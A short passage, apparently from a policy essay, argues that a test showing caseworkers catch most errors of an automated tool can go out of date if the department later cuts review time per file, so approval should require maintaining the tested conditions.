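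Even a good test could go out of date. A department might show that caseworkers with 25 minutes per file catch nine errors in ten, win approval for its tool and then cut the time to eight minutes. The result would still be accurate for the conditions tested, but not for the way the office now worked. Any approval would have to require the department to maintain the test conditions, including the number of files each caseworker receives.
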